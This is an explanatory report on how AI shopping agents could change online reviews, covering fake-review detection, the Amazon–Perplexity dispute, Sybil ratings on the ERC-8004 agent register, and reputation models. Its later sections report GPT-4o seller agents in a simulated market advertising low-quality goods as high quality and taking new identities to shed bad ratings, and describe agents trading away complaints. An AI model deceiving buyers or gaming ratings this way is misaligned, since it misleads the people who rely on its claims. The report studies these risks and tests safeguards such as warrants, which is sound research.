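Besides passing on the shop's request, an agent could ask the kettle's owner "Is the kettle all right?" a month after it arrives and post whatever she says. This would take her ten seconds instead of ten minutes. Buyers with nothing dramatic to report are the most likely to be missing from today's ratings. Of the Trustpilot ratings that Lerman and colleagues collected, 72% were five stars, 15% were one star, and 13% were in between. Dellarocas and Wood estimate that mildly dissatisfied buyers on eBay also tended not to leave feedback.

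The seller with 900 satisfied buyers and 100 mostly silent dissatisfied ones had a score of 98% positive. If agents asked every buyer and 60% of each group answered, there would be 540 good reports and 60 bad ones, and the score would be the true figure, 90%. If the seller then got careless and the number of dissatisfied buyers doubled, the score would drop by ten points instead of less than three.

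This works only if the agents record no rating for buyers who don't answer. If they filled in a good rating for each of those buyers, the score would be 94%. Agents could also skew reviews through the wording of their questions, since one that asks "What do you love about your kettle?" will collect more praise. A popular agent that asks leading questions could distort reviews across thousands of shops, whereas a shop that does so distorts only its own.

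The extra reports would also be more useful for some products than others. Airbnb's coupons brought no extra bookings, perhaps because many of the places would soon have had reviews anyway. A kettle that sells 30 units a year might otherwise go much longer before getting its first honest report.

It is less clear why a company would build such an agent. The questions would annoy some customers, and most of the benefit would go to strangers. The company could use the answers itself, since data on which kettles broke would help its agent recommend better ones, but it has little reason to publish them where competitors' agents could read them. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues raise the same worry about programmers' questions, which used to be posted in a public archive and now go into private conversations that AI companies own. Companies that run shopping agents could therefore collect more information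 than any review site about which products last, while public reviews dwindle.

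## Can platforms still find the false reviews?

A platform can rarely check a reviewer's claim that a kettle leaked. To find false reviews, it mostly looks for signs that a reviewer isn't an ordinary customer, such as fifty five-star reviews from one computer. Many honest customers who use shopping agents could show the same signs. A customer who takes $20 to delete her complaint may show none of them.

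### The evidence platforms use

A review's text is the easiest evidence to examine. Software can search for phrases that recur across reviews, or for praise too vague to describe a particular product. Yelp's software weighs hundreds of signals, and in 2025 the company improved it to catch more reviews with too little detail about the customer's experience. But text is weaker evidence now that AI can write reviews that most people mistake for human ones.

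Account history shows how long a reviewer has had an account and what else they have reviewed. Timing shows whether 40 reviews arrived in a day after weeks with none. *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* (Samantaray, 2026) describes how Google responds to a sudden spike of spam reviews for a business on Maps. Google deletes the spam, pauses new reviews and displays a notice explaining the pause. It wants to stop scammers who post fake one-star reviews and then demand payment to remove them.

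Platforms also hold device and payment data that outsiders can't see. They can use internet addresses to find supposedly unrelated reviewers who share a connection, and card details to find those who share a bank account. Either may expose Sybil identities, which are multiple accounts that one party controls and presents as independent. In 2025 Yelp put 363 warnings on business pages after finding either many suspicious positive reviews from a single internet address or reviewers possibly linked to a group that trades in reviews.

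Network evidence is the pattern of who has reviewed what. Suppose a kettle and a lamp each have 100 reviewers. If these reviewers were drawn at random from 6.1 million customers, the two products would share 0.0016 reviewers on average (100 × 100 / 6,100,000). If both sellers recruited their reviewers from the same 10,000 people who write reviews for money, the products would share one reviewer on average, about 600 times as many. Real customers don't buy at random, so products with honest reviews share more reviewers than the 0.0016 figure, but two unrelated products with several reviewers in common are still suspicious.

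### Which evidence works best

*Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2022) compared four kinds of evidence for identifying Amazon products whose sellers recruited paid reviewers on Facebook. The data covered about 1,500 of these products and 2,714 competing ones. The researchers trained a model on 80% of the products and tested whether it could identify the review buyers among the rest.

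The table gives their results. "Metadata" covers facts about the reviews such as their timing, star ratings and length. The AUC is the chance that the model rates a random product with bought reviews as more suspicious than a random competing product, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Evidence | AUC | Review-buying products caught | Competing products wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.890 | 80% | 16% |
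| Metadata | 0.874 | 75% | 14% |
| Text | 0.857 | 56% | 7% |
| Images | 0.592 | 34% | 21% |
| All four | 0.932 | 83% | 12% |

Network evidence identified more review buyers than any other single kind of evidence, but only slightly more than metadata, and it wrongly flagged more than twice as many competing products as text did. Some of those competitors may have bought reviews somewhere the researchers weren't watching, which would make the true error rate lower. The comparison leaves out device and payment data, which might work better than anything in the table.

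Network evidence should also last longer than text evidence, which is the stronger argument for it. A paid reviewer can easily change her wording, but a seller would struggle to enlarge the pool of people who will write reviews for money. On a typical day, He and colleagues found about 23 Facebook groups with an average of 16,000 members, so at most about 368,000 people, and some 13,000 requests for reviews. Sellers who draw on the same groups end up with the same reviewers. The text results come from reviews written before ChatGPT and would probably be worse now, whereas shared reviewers leave the same pattern whether a person or a model writes the reviews.

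He and his colleagues also tried the method without giving the software data on which products had purchased reviews. They sorted about 65,000 home and kitchen products into 20 groups. Two of the groups held 3.4% of the products but about 70% of those suspected of having purchased reviews. This test is weaker because the researchers identified the suspected products with their own earlier model, which they had trained partly on the same network patterns.

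Outsiders can find many recruited reviewers too. *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* (2026) presents a method that uses only public data. The method identified 92.2% of the reviewers the researchers had separately observed in recruitment campaigns. Of the 100 bursts of reviews it ranked most suspicious, 87 were for products that sellers had promoted in Facebook groups. Reviewers recruited in other ways may be harder to find.

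### What platforms remove

Trustpilot removed 7.8 million reviews in 2025, up from 4.5 million in 2024, and its software found 91% of them, according to Trustpilot's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Tripadvisor (2025) reports every two years, so its latest figures cover 2024, when it stopped 2.7 million fraudulent reviews. Just over half of them were "review boosting", in which owners, staff or others connected to a business praise it.

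| Platform | Year | What it counted | Number | Share of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Maps | 2025 | Reviews blocked or removed for breaking any policy | More than 292 million | About 23% |
| Trustpilot | 2025 | Reviews removed | 7.8 million | 11% |
| Yelp | 2025 | Reviews removed by staff or through account closures | About 2.4 million | 11% |
| Tripadvisor | 2024 | Fraudulent reviews | 2.7 million | 9% |

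These figures don't show which site has the most fakes, because each platform counts something different. Google's total can include obscene reviews from genuine customers. The table leaves out a further 17% of reviews that Yelp's software did not recommend. Trustpilot describes its removals as "fake reviews" in one part of its report and as content that doesn't meet its guidelines in another.

Amazon doesn't appear to have published a comparable total for 2025. Amazon's *The Coalition for Trusted Reviews brings industry leaders together* describes how the company shares information about review fraud with Booking.com, Expedia, Glassdoor and others.

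These numbers don't show how many false reviews remain. If all 7.8 million reviews that Trustpilot removed were fake and it caught 90% of fakes, about 870,000 got through. If it caught half, 7.8 million got through. The 91% figure doesn't help, because it is only the share of removed reviews that software found.

More removals don't necessarily mean that a site is getting cleaner. Trustpilot introduced new detection models in 2025, which would raise the number of reviews it removed even if the number of fakes stayed the same. But it also told investors that it and the wider industry were seeing more fake reviews. The public figures don't show how much each of these contributed.

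Auditors could better estimate how many fake reviews a platform misses by planting some and counting how many stay up. If an auditor planted 200 with the platform's permission and 60 stayed up, the platform would be missing about 30% of fakes of that kind. The British consumer organisation Which? did something similar on a small scale when it bought fake reviews, some of which got past Google and Trustpilot.

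Which?'s *Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews* describes a fake review that should have been easy to catch. It said in French that both the company and the reviews were fake, and two reviewers posted it within two days of each other. One of the fake reviewers had also praised a business that was already under a Trustpilot warning for misleading behaviour. That business still had 4.9 stars, and 91% of its five-star ratings came from people who had reviewed nothing else. Trustpilot removed suspected fakes after Which? contacted it. These cases show that some obvious fakes get through, but a handful of purchases is too few to establish how often.

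### How honest agents blur the signals

Suppose 500 people buy the same kettle on Black Friday through the same shopping agent. A month later, the agent asks the buyers what they think of it, and 250 answer. It tidies up their answers and posts them. The platform receives 250 reviews of one kettle on one day, in similar prose, from one company's servers, with each form filled in within seconds. Every review is honest, but these patterns could lead a detector trained on human customers' behavior to remove them all.

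Some agents would leave platforms more signals for finding false reviews. An agent that runs on the customer's computer uses her internet connection, so different customers' reviews don't all come from one address. An agent that posts the customer's exact words won't make her sound like everyone else.

Network evidence should remain more reliable because each review still comes from a separate customer's account, but agents could weaken it too. A customer links every pair of products she reviews. If she reviews four products, she links six pairs, but if her agent asks about everything she buys and she reviews 40, she links 780. Customers who take the same agent's advice will also tend to buy the same kettle and toaster. Both changes would create more links between products without false reviews, so platforms would have to relearn how many shared reviewers are normal.

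Platforms can still look for evidence that sellers are recruiting reviewers, because agents don't obscure it. A seller who advertises for five-star reviewers is breaking the rules, whatever the resulting reviews look like. Yelp's staff look for these offers on other sites, and in 2025 they found more than 1,100 groups, posts or people apparently trying to trade or pay for reviews. They sent over 1,020 reports to sites such as Facebook and Reddit, which acted on 60% of them.

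### When most flags are wrong

Because most reviews are honest, a detector that makes few mistakes can still wrongly flag many honest reviews. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 reviews are false. A detector that catches 90% of the false ones and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones will flag 90 false reviews and 18 honest ones, so 83% of its flags will be correct.

If customers start using agents to draft honest reviews, the detector might wrongly flag 20% of honest reviews instead of 2%. It would still catch 90 false reviews but would also flag 180 honest ones, so only 33% of its flags would be right. Even if agents drafted only half of the honest reviews, the overall rate would reach 20% if the detector flagged 38% of those and still flagged 2% of the rest.

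The platform could demand stronger evidence before flagging a review, but it would then miss more fakes. The last row of the table shows this case, assuming that stricter standards bring wrongful flags back down to 2% and that the detector then catches only half of the false reviews.

| Situation | False reviews removed | Honest reviews removed | Flags that are right | False share of remaining reviews |
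|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 90 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 83% | 1.1% |
| With agents, same detector | 90 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 33% | 1.4% |
| With agents, stricter standards | 50 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 74% | 5.4% |

With the same detector, the remaining reviews are still nearly all honest, but the platform loses 180 real customers' reports. A popular kettle can lose a fifth of its honest reviews without much harm to shoppers, but a new seller with five reviews might lose the only one that mentions a leak.

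Some platforms already remove honest reviews because AI wrote them. Becky Foley, who runs Tripadvisor's trust and safety team, told CNBC that most AI-written reviews on the site are not fake and come from ordinary travellers who wanted to polish their writing. Tripadvisor still removed 214,000 AI-written reviews in 2024, to spare readers what Foley calls a "sea of sameness". Yelp also bans reviewers from using outside AI tools to write reviews, and in 2025 it filtered out nearly 500,000 reviews it suspected of breaking this rule. If Foley is right, Tripadvisor's count of AI-written reviews is a poor measure of how many reviewers are lying.

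Wrongful flags may fall mostly on newcomers. *Auditing Yelp's Business Ranking and Review Recommendation Through the Lens of Fairness* (Singhal, Pacheco and colleagues, 2025) found that Yelp's software was less likely to recommend reviews by people with few friends and few earlier reviews on the site. This doesn't prove that the software is wrong, since suspicion of new accounts is generally reasonable. But agents could improve ratings by getting the missing reports of customers who have never written a review. Those reports would come from new accounts and be drafted by AI, so a detector could easily discard them.

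Platforms can limit the harm from mistakes by choosing milder penalties. Sherry He and colleagues suggest moving suspected products down the search results instead of banning their sellers. A ban does a lot of harm when the detector is wrong, and it gives sellers a reason to try to get a competitor banned by buying it fake reviews. Tripadvisor already lowers offenders' rankings for a year and puts a red badge on repeat offenders' listings, according to CNBC.

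### What a verified purchase proves

The verified-purchase label makes fake reviews more expensive but doesn't prevent them, because the seller can refund the reviewer. Most of the sellers that He and colleagues studied had their recruits buy the product on Amazon, post a five-star review and then collect a refund through PayPal.

*Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* estimates that about one in eight verified five-star reviews in a large dataset of Amazon reviews up to 2023 fit patterns that strongly suggest organised recruitment. For all five-star reviews, the figure was nearly one in five. A verified review is therefore less likely to be suspect, but the label doesn't guarantee that it is genuine. Some of the reviews that fit the suspicious patterns may also be genuine.

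A "verified purchase" label now shows only that the account placed the order. Before software could shop, it also suggested that a person had chosen the product, received it and decided what to write, but an agent could post the review before the customer has opened the box.

A traded rating can pass almost every check. The customer who accepts $20 to delete her honest complaint has a genuine account and a genuine purchase, and nothing connects her to a group of paid reviewers.

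The platform may have a record that a customer deleted her complaint two days after a refund. But a customer might also delete a complaint because the seller apologised and sent a working replacement. A pattern across many customers is more informative. If buyers usually withdraw 5% of complaints but withdraw 40% of those about one seller, the platform has reason to investigate, though the seller may simply be good at fixing problems. The platform would need messages or a witness to be sure that she was trading refunds for withdrawals.

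Platforms therefore depend on people coming forward. In 2025 Yelp put 128 warnings on business pages after receiving evidence that someone had offered payment or another incentive to write, change, prevent or remove reviews. That is a tiny number for a site that received 22 million reviews, but such offers may be rare or just rarely reported. Tripadvisor warned about 9,000 businesses in 2024 over rewards for positive reviews. It also linked 360,000 removed reviews to schemes in which businesses rewarded their own staff for them. Those schemes are easier to detect than a single deleted complaint because they produce many reviews that a platform can compare.

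### Identifying agents and shutting them out

Platforms could judge agents' reviews more fairly if they could identify them. A browser or other program normally identifies itself to each website with a short label called a user-agent string. Websites also publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the parts of the site that bots should not visit. In August 2025 Amazon updated its file to exclude bots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*. Both methods work only if the companies that make the bots cooperate.

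Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity began over this kind of identification. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop for its user. In October 2025, Amazon's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025) told Perplexity to identify the assistant openly and stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 and won a preliminary injunction (a temporary court order) against Perplexity in March 2026.

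The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the order on August 4, 2026. Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American anti-hacking law that forbids accessing a computer without authorisation, and on a similar Californian law. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that the court found the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon, because Comet runs on the customer's own computer and loads Amazon's pages there. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, but those servers never contact Amazon's.

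The court limited its ruling to these anti-hacking claims and to the way Comet's assistant works, so the ruling doesn't give agents a general right to shop on Amazon. It left open whether Amazon could win on other grounds, and the outcome might differ for an agent that connected to Amazon from its maker's own servers. On September 10 the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity, MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

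Amazon then changed its approach, filing an amended complaint on September 21 that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon had begun blocking Meta's Muse the evening before, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the agent's service. Muse's users saw a message that an unauthorised AI agent was violating the conditions they had agreed to as Amazon customers. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse can use passwords without seeing them.

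eBay has also changed its terms. Its user agreement already banned robots that lacked its permission, but since February 20, 2026, it has specifically named "buy-for-me agents" and "LLM-driven bots", meaning bots that run on large language models. Value Added Resource's *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents* prints the old and new wording. The ban covers using eBay "for any purpose", so it should apply to an agent that leaves feedback as well as one that buys. eBay had added a similar ban to its instructions for bots in December 2025, according to CX Network's *eBay puts third-party AI agents on watchlist*.

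These bans could reduce the number of reviews that agents post, but they do little about traded ratings, since an agent can bargain with a seller by email or telephone. The bans also give makers a reason not to identify their agents, because identified agents are the easiest to block. If platforms admitted agents that identified themselves, they could expect the 250 kettle reviews to share servers and wording, and judge them on other evidence. They would still need another way to find out whether each customer had used the kettle and what she thought of it.

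## What has happened where software agents rate one another?

In a few new markets, AI agents can hire other AI agents for jobs such as analysing data or making trades, and rate them afterwards. These markets have almost none of the checks that retail platforms use against false reviews, so they provide early evidence of what happens to ratings when software can post them freely.

### A register that anyone can write in

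ERC-8004 is a set of rules for publicly recording who software agents are and how well they perform. It went live on January 29, 2026, on the Ethereum blockchain (a public database that many computers maintain together and no single company controls). Within days it was also running on two similar blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base. Anyone can register an agent and link to a file describing what it does. Anyone except the agent's owner or operators can rate it by submitting a number and a label or two, such as "quality" or "uptime". The only cost is a small fee for using the blockchain.

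*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the entries on all three blockchains up to May 13, 2026. By then people had registered 173,473 agents, and the register held about 155,000 ratings. Most of the agents were placeholders. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description that listed a service.

Reviewers can attach proof that they paid the agent or gave it a task, but at least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain had no such proof. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the type of digital-dollar payment that agents normally use. Some of the others may have paid in another way or used a free service.

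The ratings also had no common scale. Some reviewers used the label "review" for marks out of five and others for marks out of 100, so a simple average would treat four stars out of five as 4%. On Base, hundreds of entries recorded an agent's revenue in the field meant for its score.

The rules set almost no limit on the size of a rating either, so one reviewer can move an average as far as they like. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, one more rating of

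(n + 1) × t − n × m

changes the average to t. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero. A retail site prevents this by accepting only one to five stars. But a cap alone would not have protected most of these agents, because they had so few ratings. With scores limited to 100, one perfect rating would still have been enough to lift the median agent's average to 90.

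### How many reviewers were independent

Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybil identities by tracing where reviewers' first funds came from. A reviewer needs a wallet, which is an account on the blockchain, and a new wallet needs some currency to pay the fees. The researchers identified who had sent each wallet its first funds, then who had first funded that sender, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose wallets traced back to the same source.

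| Blockchain | Reviewers | Reviewers flagged as Sybils | Ratings from flagged reviewers | Rated agents with no valid feedback once these are removed | Median cost of a false rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 618 | 73.5% | 41.4% | 15.8% | $0.055 |
| BNB Smart Chain | 76 | 59.2% | 96.3% | 77.9% | $0.0042 |
| Base | 3,073 | 90.6% | 92.6% | 86.8% | $0.0027 |

This method can link strangers, because two people who buy their first currency from the same exchange may have the same first funder. The flagged shares are therefore too high if they include customers of exchanges. The method also misses some Sybils, because it ignores wallets that received their first funds from a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain. One operator on Base used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a perfect score of 100, and 79 of the wallets then did nothing more.

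On BNB Smart Chain, one source had funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of all the ratings there. Most of their scores were exactly 70, which would be an odd score to pay for. Among agents rated by both flagged and unflagged reviewers, the flagged ratings raised the median agent's average by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain. Some of the flagged ratings may therefore have come from automated testing or bulk scoring rather than attempts to deceive buyers.

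These ratings would be a poor guide for a buyer. Xiong and colleagues compared the scores of 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, and found no correlation between the two. If the ratings measured quality, good agents should have scored well on both, although reviewers on the two blockchains may have been judging different things.

The study did not examine whether anyone lost money by trusting a false rating. Most agents had little business to protect or steal. On Base, the median agent with payments the researchers could trace had received only $0.70, which was still 259 times the cost of a false rating. The danger would grow with larger payments, since AI buyers tend to follow displayed ratings closely. *AgentValve* (2026) points out that a reputation score does not limit how much a buyer's agent can lose if the agent uses only that score to decide what to pay.

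Unlike retail sites, the register keeps withdrawn ratings and marks them as revoked. If a seller paid reviewers to withdraw complaints, other buyers could still see that the complaints had existed. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) contains 980 ratings from 197 addresses, none of them revoked, so nobody in that sample had sold a withdrawal. An agent could still have taken money to post praise or stay silent.

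### Why shops are better protected

ERC-8004's designers knew that Sybils could distort its averages. In the specification, they warn against averaging everyone's ratings and leave readers to choose which reviewers to trust. They expected other developers to build systems that rate the reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that these systems did not yet exist. Their study therefore measured ratings without the main intended defence against Sybils.

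Retail platforms also make false reviews far more expensive. At the median fee, 100 false ratings on Base cost 27 cents. A seller who wants 100 verified reviews of a kettle that costs $15 to make has to give away $1,500 worth of kettles. Retailers can also compare reviewers' devices and payment cards, delete reviews and close accounts. The 90.6% figure is therefore a worst case, not a forecast for Amazon. Sites that accept reviews without a purchase are closer to ERC-8004, but they too can filter and delete reviews.

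Some developers are trying to make agents' ratings of one another more reliable. Chard (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, presents Cairn, a platform where agents look up other agents' opinions of a data source or tool before using it and submit ratings backed by evidence afterwards. Cairn gives old ratings less weight and treats scores based on few ratings cautiously. In the simplest version of this approach, an item's score is

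(good ratings + 1) / (all ratings + 2).

One good rating then produces a score of 67% instead of 100%, so a single reviewer can't make an unknown agent look excellent. But 100 good ratings from Sybils would still produce a score of 99%, so the evidence behind each rating matters.

### Starting again under a new name

Cheap identities also let a cheat escape its own bad ratings. Friedman and Resnick's *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) is an early economic analysis of this problem. Suppose a seller gains $10 by passing off a used part as new, and each complaint costs it $200 in later profit. If it can instead open a new account for $5 and lose $30 in profit while rebuilding its record, a complaint costs it at most $35. Honesty is then more profitable only if more than 29% of cheated buyers complain, up from 5%. The seller can also cheat many buyers before it restarts and still lose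 only $35.

Buyers can defend themselves by distrusting every seller without a record. That makes restarting under a new identity more expensive, but it also forces honest newcomers to sell cheaply until they have enough ratings.

### When a good reputation is worth cashing in

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) use a mathematical model in *Tempting the Agent* to show that sellers with excellent ratings aren't always safe to deal with. A better reputation gives an agent more future business to lose if it cheats, but clients also trust it with more money, which it could steal.

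In the model, an agent handles v dollars of business in each period. It can do the work honestly and earn a share f as its fee, or steal a larger share θ and start again at a cost of K. Cheating pays when

(θ − f) × v − K + N > H.

H is the present value of the agent's future profits if it stays honest, after the cost of good service, and N is the present value of its future profits if it cheats and starts again.

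Suppose an agent can either steal 70% of the money it handles or earn a 6% fee. It values a dollar next period at 90 cents today. Starting over under a new identity costs $50, and that identity would handle only $10 per period. Suppose also that reputations change so slowly that each identity's business stays about the same. If the agent handles $1,000 per period, stealing brings in $700, minus $50 to start over, plus about $5 from the new identity's future fees, or about $655. Honest work earns $60 in this and every later period, which is worth $600 today, so the agent does better by cheating. If it handles only $400 per period, cheating is worth about $235 and honest work $240, so it does better by staying honest.

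When reputations change this slowly, a better reputation increases the temptation to cheat only if

θ > f / (1 − β),

where β is the present value of a dollar in the next period. In the example, the right-hand side is 0.06 / 0.10, or 0.6, which is less than the 0.7 that the agent can steal. If a dollar in the next period were worth 95 cents, the right-hand side would be 1.2. No agent can steal more than all the money, so a better reputation would then always strengthen the case for honesty. Gatta and colleagues note that β is closer to 1 when clients arrive more often, since the agent then has less time to wait for its next fee.

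A stake, a deposit the agent loses if it cheats, can remove the temptation. Suppose the agent must stake 20% of the money it handles, and tying up that money costs it 3% of the stake per period. The agent with $1,000 of business would now get about $455 from cheating and $540 from honest work.

Honest agents also pay for this protection. The stake costs this agent $6 per period, a tenth of its fee. Gatta and colleagues also find that a larger stake never increases the effort honest agents put into good service and can reduce it, because the extra business that effort attracts is worth less to them. The researchers therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating.

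The model also helps explain why traded ratings are dangerous. Gatta and colleagues find that cheating is more attractive to an agent with an established reputation if the agent can keep much of its record afterwards than if it has to start again. A seller who buys off every complaint keeps almost all of its record, so N is nearly as large as H, and little besides the cost of the payments deters the seller from cheating.

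These results are theoretical and fit some markets better than others. An agent that manages clients' money can disappear with a large sum at once, but a shop that sends out bad kettles gains only a little from each sale. A retail seller would need many open orders before exploiting its good reputation became as tempting as in the example.

### A simulated market of AI buyers and sellers

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents take such opportunities in a simulated market called TruthMarketTwin. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all controlled by OpenAI's GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. The researchers ran each version of the market five times.

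In each round, sellers privately chose to make high-quality or low-quality goods, then chose which quality to advertise. Buyers learned the true quality after paying and gave the seller a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The market set prices at $8 for goods advertised as high quality and $3 for the rest. High-quality goods cost $4 to make and were worth $12 to a buyer, while low-quality goods cost $2 and were worth $4.

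In one version, sellers could also back a claim with a warrant, which is money the seller forfeits if a buyer shows the claim to be false. The warrant on a claim of high quality was $8. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and received the $8 if it was false.

| What the seller does | Seller's gain per item | Buyer's gain per item |
|---|---|---|
| Sells high quality honestly | $4 | $4 |
| Sells low quality honestly | $1 | $1 |
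| Sells low quality as high, without a successful challenge | $6 | −$4 |
| Sells low quality as high with a warrant, and the buyer challenges | −$2 | $3 |

If buyers challenge a share p of false warranted claims, a cheating seller gains an average of 6 − 8p dollars per item. That is less than the $4 gained by selling high-quality goods honestly if buyers challenge more than a quarter of the false claims.

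The researchers also interviewed the sellers in every round of the market without warrants. They described five situations and made each seller choose between exploiting the situation and behaving well:

- All the sellers said they would switch to low quality if it were the final round.
- If they had many bad reviews, 63.4% would take a new identity.
- At the start, before buyers knew anything about them, 43.4% would sell low quality.
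- To build up a reputation quickly, 23.2% would cut their prices.
- While their ratings were delayed, 16.2% would act dishonestly.

These answers are replies to leading questions, though Lei and colleagues treat them as evidence of what the sellers intended. When the researchers asked about new identities, they told every seller that it had many bad reviews because of its past fraud, even if it had always been honest. When they asked about cutting prices, they offered something that sellers in this market could not do.

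The sellers' actions are better evidence. They took new identities about 11 times per run, and 26% of the items they listed were low-quality goods advertised as high quality. They had been told to maximise profit and that they could advertise any quality they liked, but they had not been told to deceive buyers.

### What warrants changed

Lei and colleagues then compared markets with and without warrants. The table shows the average results per run.

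| Result | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Items sold | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| High-quality items sold honestly | 216.0 | 364.6 |
| Low-quality items sold as high quality | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

With warrants, the share of deceptive sales fell from 13% to 3%, and buyers and sellers both gained. But the figures suggest sellers hardly ever lost a stake. The 14 deceptive sales earned $84, or the full $6 each, so those sellers must have either sold without warrants or escaped a challenge. The warrants seem to have worked by persuading more sellers to offer good products, rather than by punishing those who cheated.

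A seller who wanted to cheat could leave out the warrant, because buyers bought everything on offer. More careful buyers would refuse any product advertised as high quality without a warrant, so deceptive sellers would have to risk a stake or sell nothing.

The simulation is also a poor test of ratings because buyers bought every item, however bad the seller's record, so a thumbs-down never reduced a seller's sales. A seller seeking only profit could have spent its $18 budget each round on nine low-quality items, sold them all as high quality and earned $54, compared with $16 from four honestly described high-quality items. The GPT-4o sellers were therefore much more honest than their incentives gave them reason to be, and the simulation can't show whether ratings would have restrained them if buyers had avoided badly rated sellers.

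Deception also varied a lot between sets of runs. Sellers listed an average of 131.6 deceptive items per run in the results reported alongside the interviews, but 45.8 in the ratings-only market used for the comparison with warrants. That difference is larger than the drop from 45.8 to 14.0 when warrants were available. With only five runs per condition, the finding that warrants reduced deception is more believable than the estimate of how much they reduced it. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may be better at finding profitable deceptions or more reluctant to use them.

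Warrants prevented far fewer deceptive sales in one of three tests of sellers under financial pressure. At the start of each run, the researchers posted a message to the sellers about higher platform fees, an urgent debt or a price war. Warrants reduced deceptive sales from 7.4 per run to none after the message about fees and from 9.6 to 1.0 after the message about debt, but only from 9.8 to 8.0 after the message about a price war. Buyers and sellers still gained more with warrants than without them in all three tests.

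Lei and colleagues suggest that a price war weakens warrants by squeezing honest sellers' profits. But the sellers were only told that competitors had cut their prices, and actual prices and profits did not change. Even a real price cut might not have mattered. If the price of high-quality goods fell by $2, honest and deceptive sellers would both earn $2 less per item, and cheating with a warrant would still become unprofitable once buyers challenged a quarter of the false claims. The sellers may have been reacting to the wording, or the weak result may be due to chance, since the number of deceptive sales varied widely between runs.

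Without warrants, the pressure tests also produced only seven to ten deceptive sales per run, compared with 46 in the calm market. Sellers could message each other only in the pressure tests, so the comparison can't separate the effect of pressure from the effect of messaging.

### Human buyers and expert services

Warrants have also worked with human buyers. Lei and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Mehta and others, *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, in which people bought from AI sellers. The sellers advertised deceptively when ratings were the only safeguard. Warrants reduced the deception and raised honest sellers' profits. It is encouraging that the two studies agree, but they are not fully independent, since Mehta worked on both and they used the same warrant design.

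A warrant should also be harder to trade away than a review. A buyer gains nothing by posting a complaint, so her agent might drop it for 50 cents. In TruthMarketTwin, a valid challenge earns her $7 (the $8 stake minus the $1 fee), so a seller would have to pay her at least $7 to drop it. The seller made only $6 by cheating, so the deal would leave it at least $1 worse off than if it had sold nothing. Later buyers still wouldn't learn about the deception, but the seller would have little reason to repeat it.

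This protection works only if someone can tell whether the claim was true. In the simulation, buyers always learned the quality of what they had bought, and the software settled every challenge correctly for $1. With a real kettle, someone would have to examine it and decide whether it leaked because of a fault or because the customer dropped it, which could easily cost more than the kettle.

Claims about expert services are even harder to check. After a car repair, for example, the customer may know that the car runs but not whether it needed the new part she paid for. She could be cheated and still give the garage five stars, and she would have no reason to challenge a warrant. *LLM-agent interactions on markets with information asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated AI agents trading this kind of service, with ratings but no warrants.

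## Do the laws on fake reviews reach shopping agents?

Under the main US rule on fake reviews, a seller who pays a customer $20 for a five-star review risks a fine of more than $50,000. The rule doesn't apply if the seller instead pays her $20 to delete an honest complaint, although this also misleads later shoppers. It exempts the customer in both cases, and an AI agent acting for her could propose such deals to every shop she uses.

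### What the American rule bans

The main American law on fake reviews is the *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency. It has been in force since October 21, 2024. The table summarises its most relevant bans, based on the text attached to the FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025).

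| What the rule bans | Who must obey | Knowledge the ban requires |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, creating or selling a fake review | Businesses | None stated |
| Buying a fake review of one's own business or products | Businesses | Knew or should have known it was fake |
| Giving a reward in exchange for a review that expresses a particular sentiment | Businesses | None stated |
| Using groundless legal threats, physical threats or intimidation to prevent or remove a review | Anyone | None stated |
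| Using a false public accusation to prevent or remove a review | Anyone | Knew it was false, or was reckless about it |
| Hiding negative reviews on one's own site while implying that it shows most or all reviews | Businesses | None stated |

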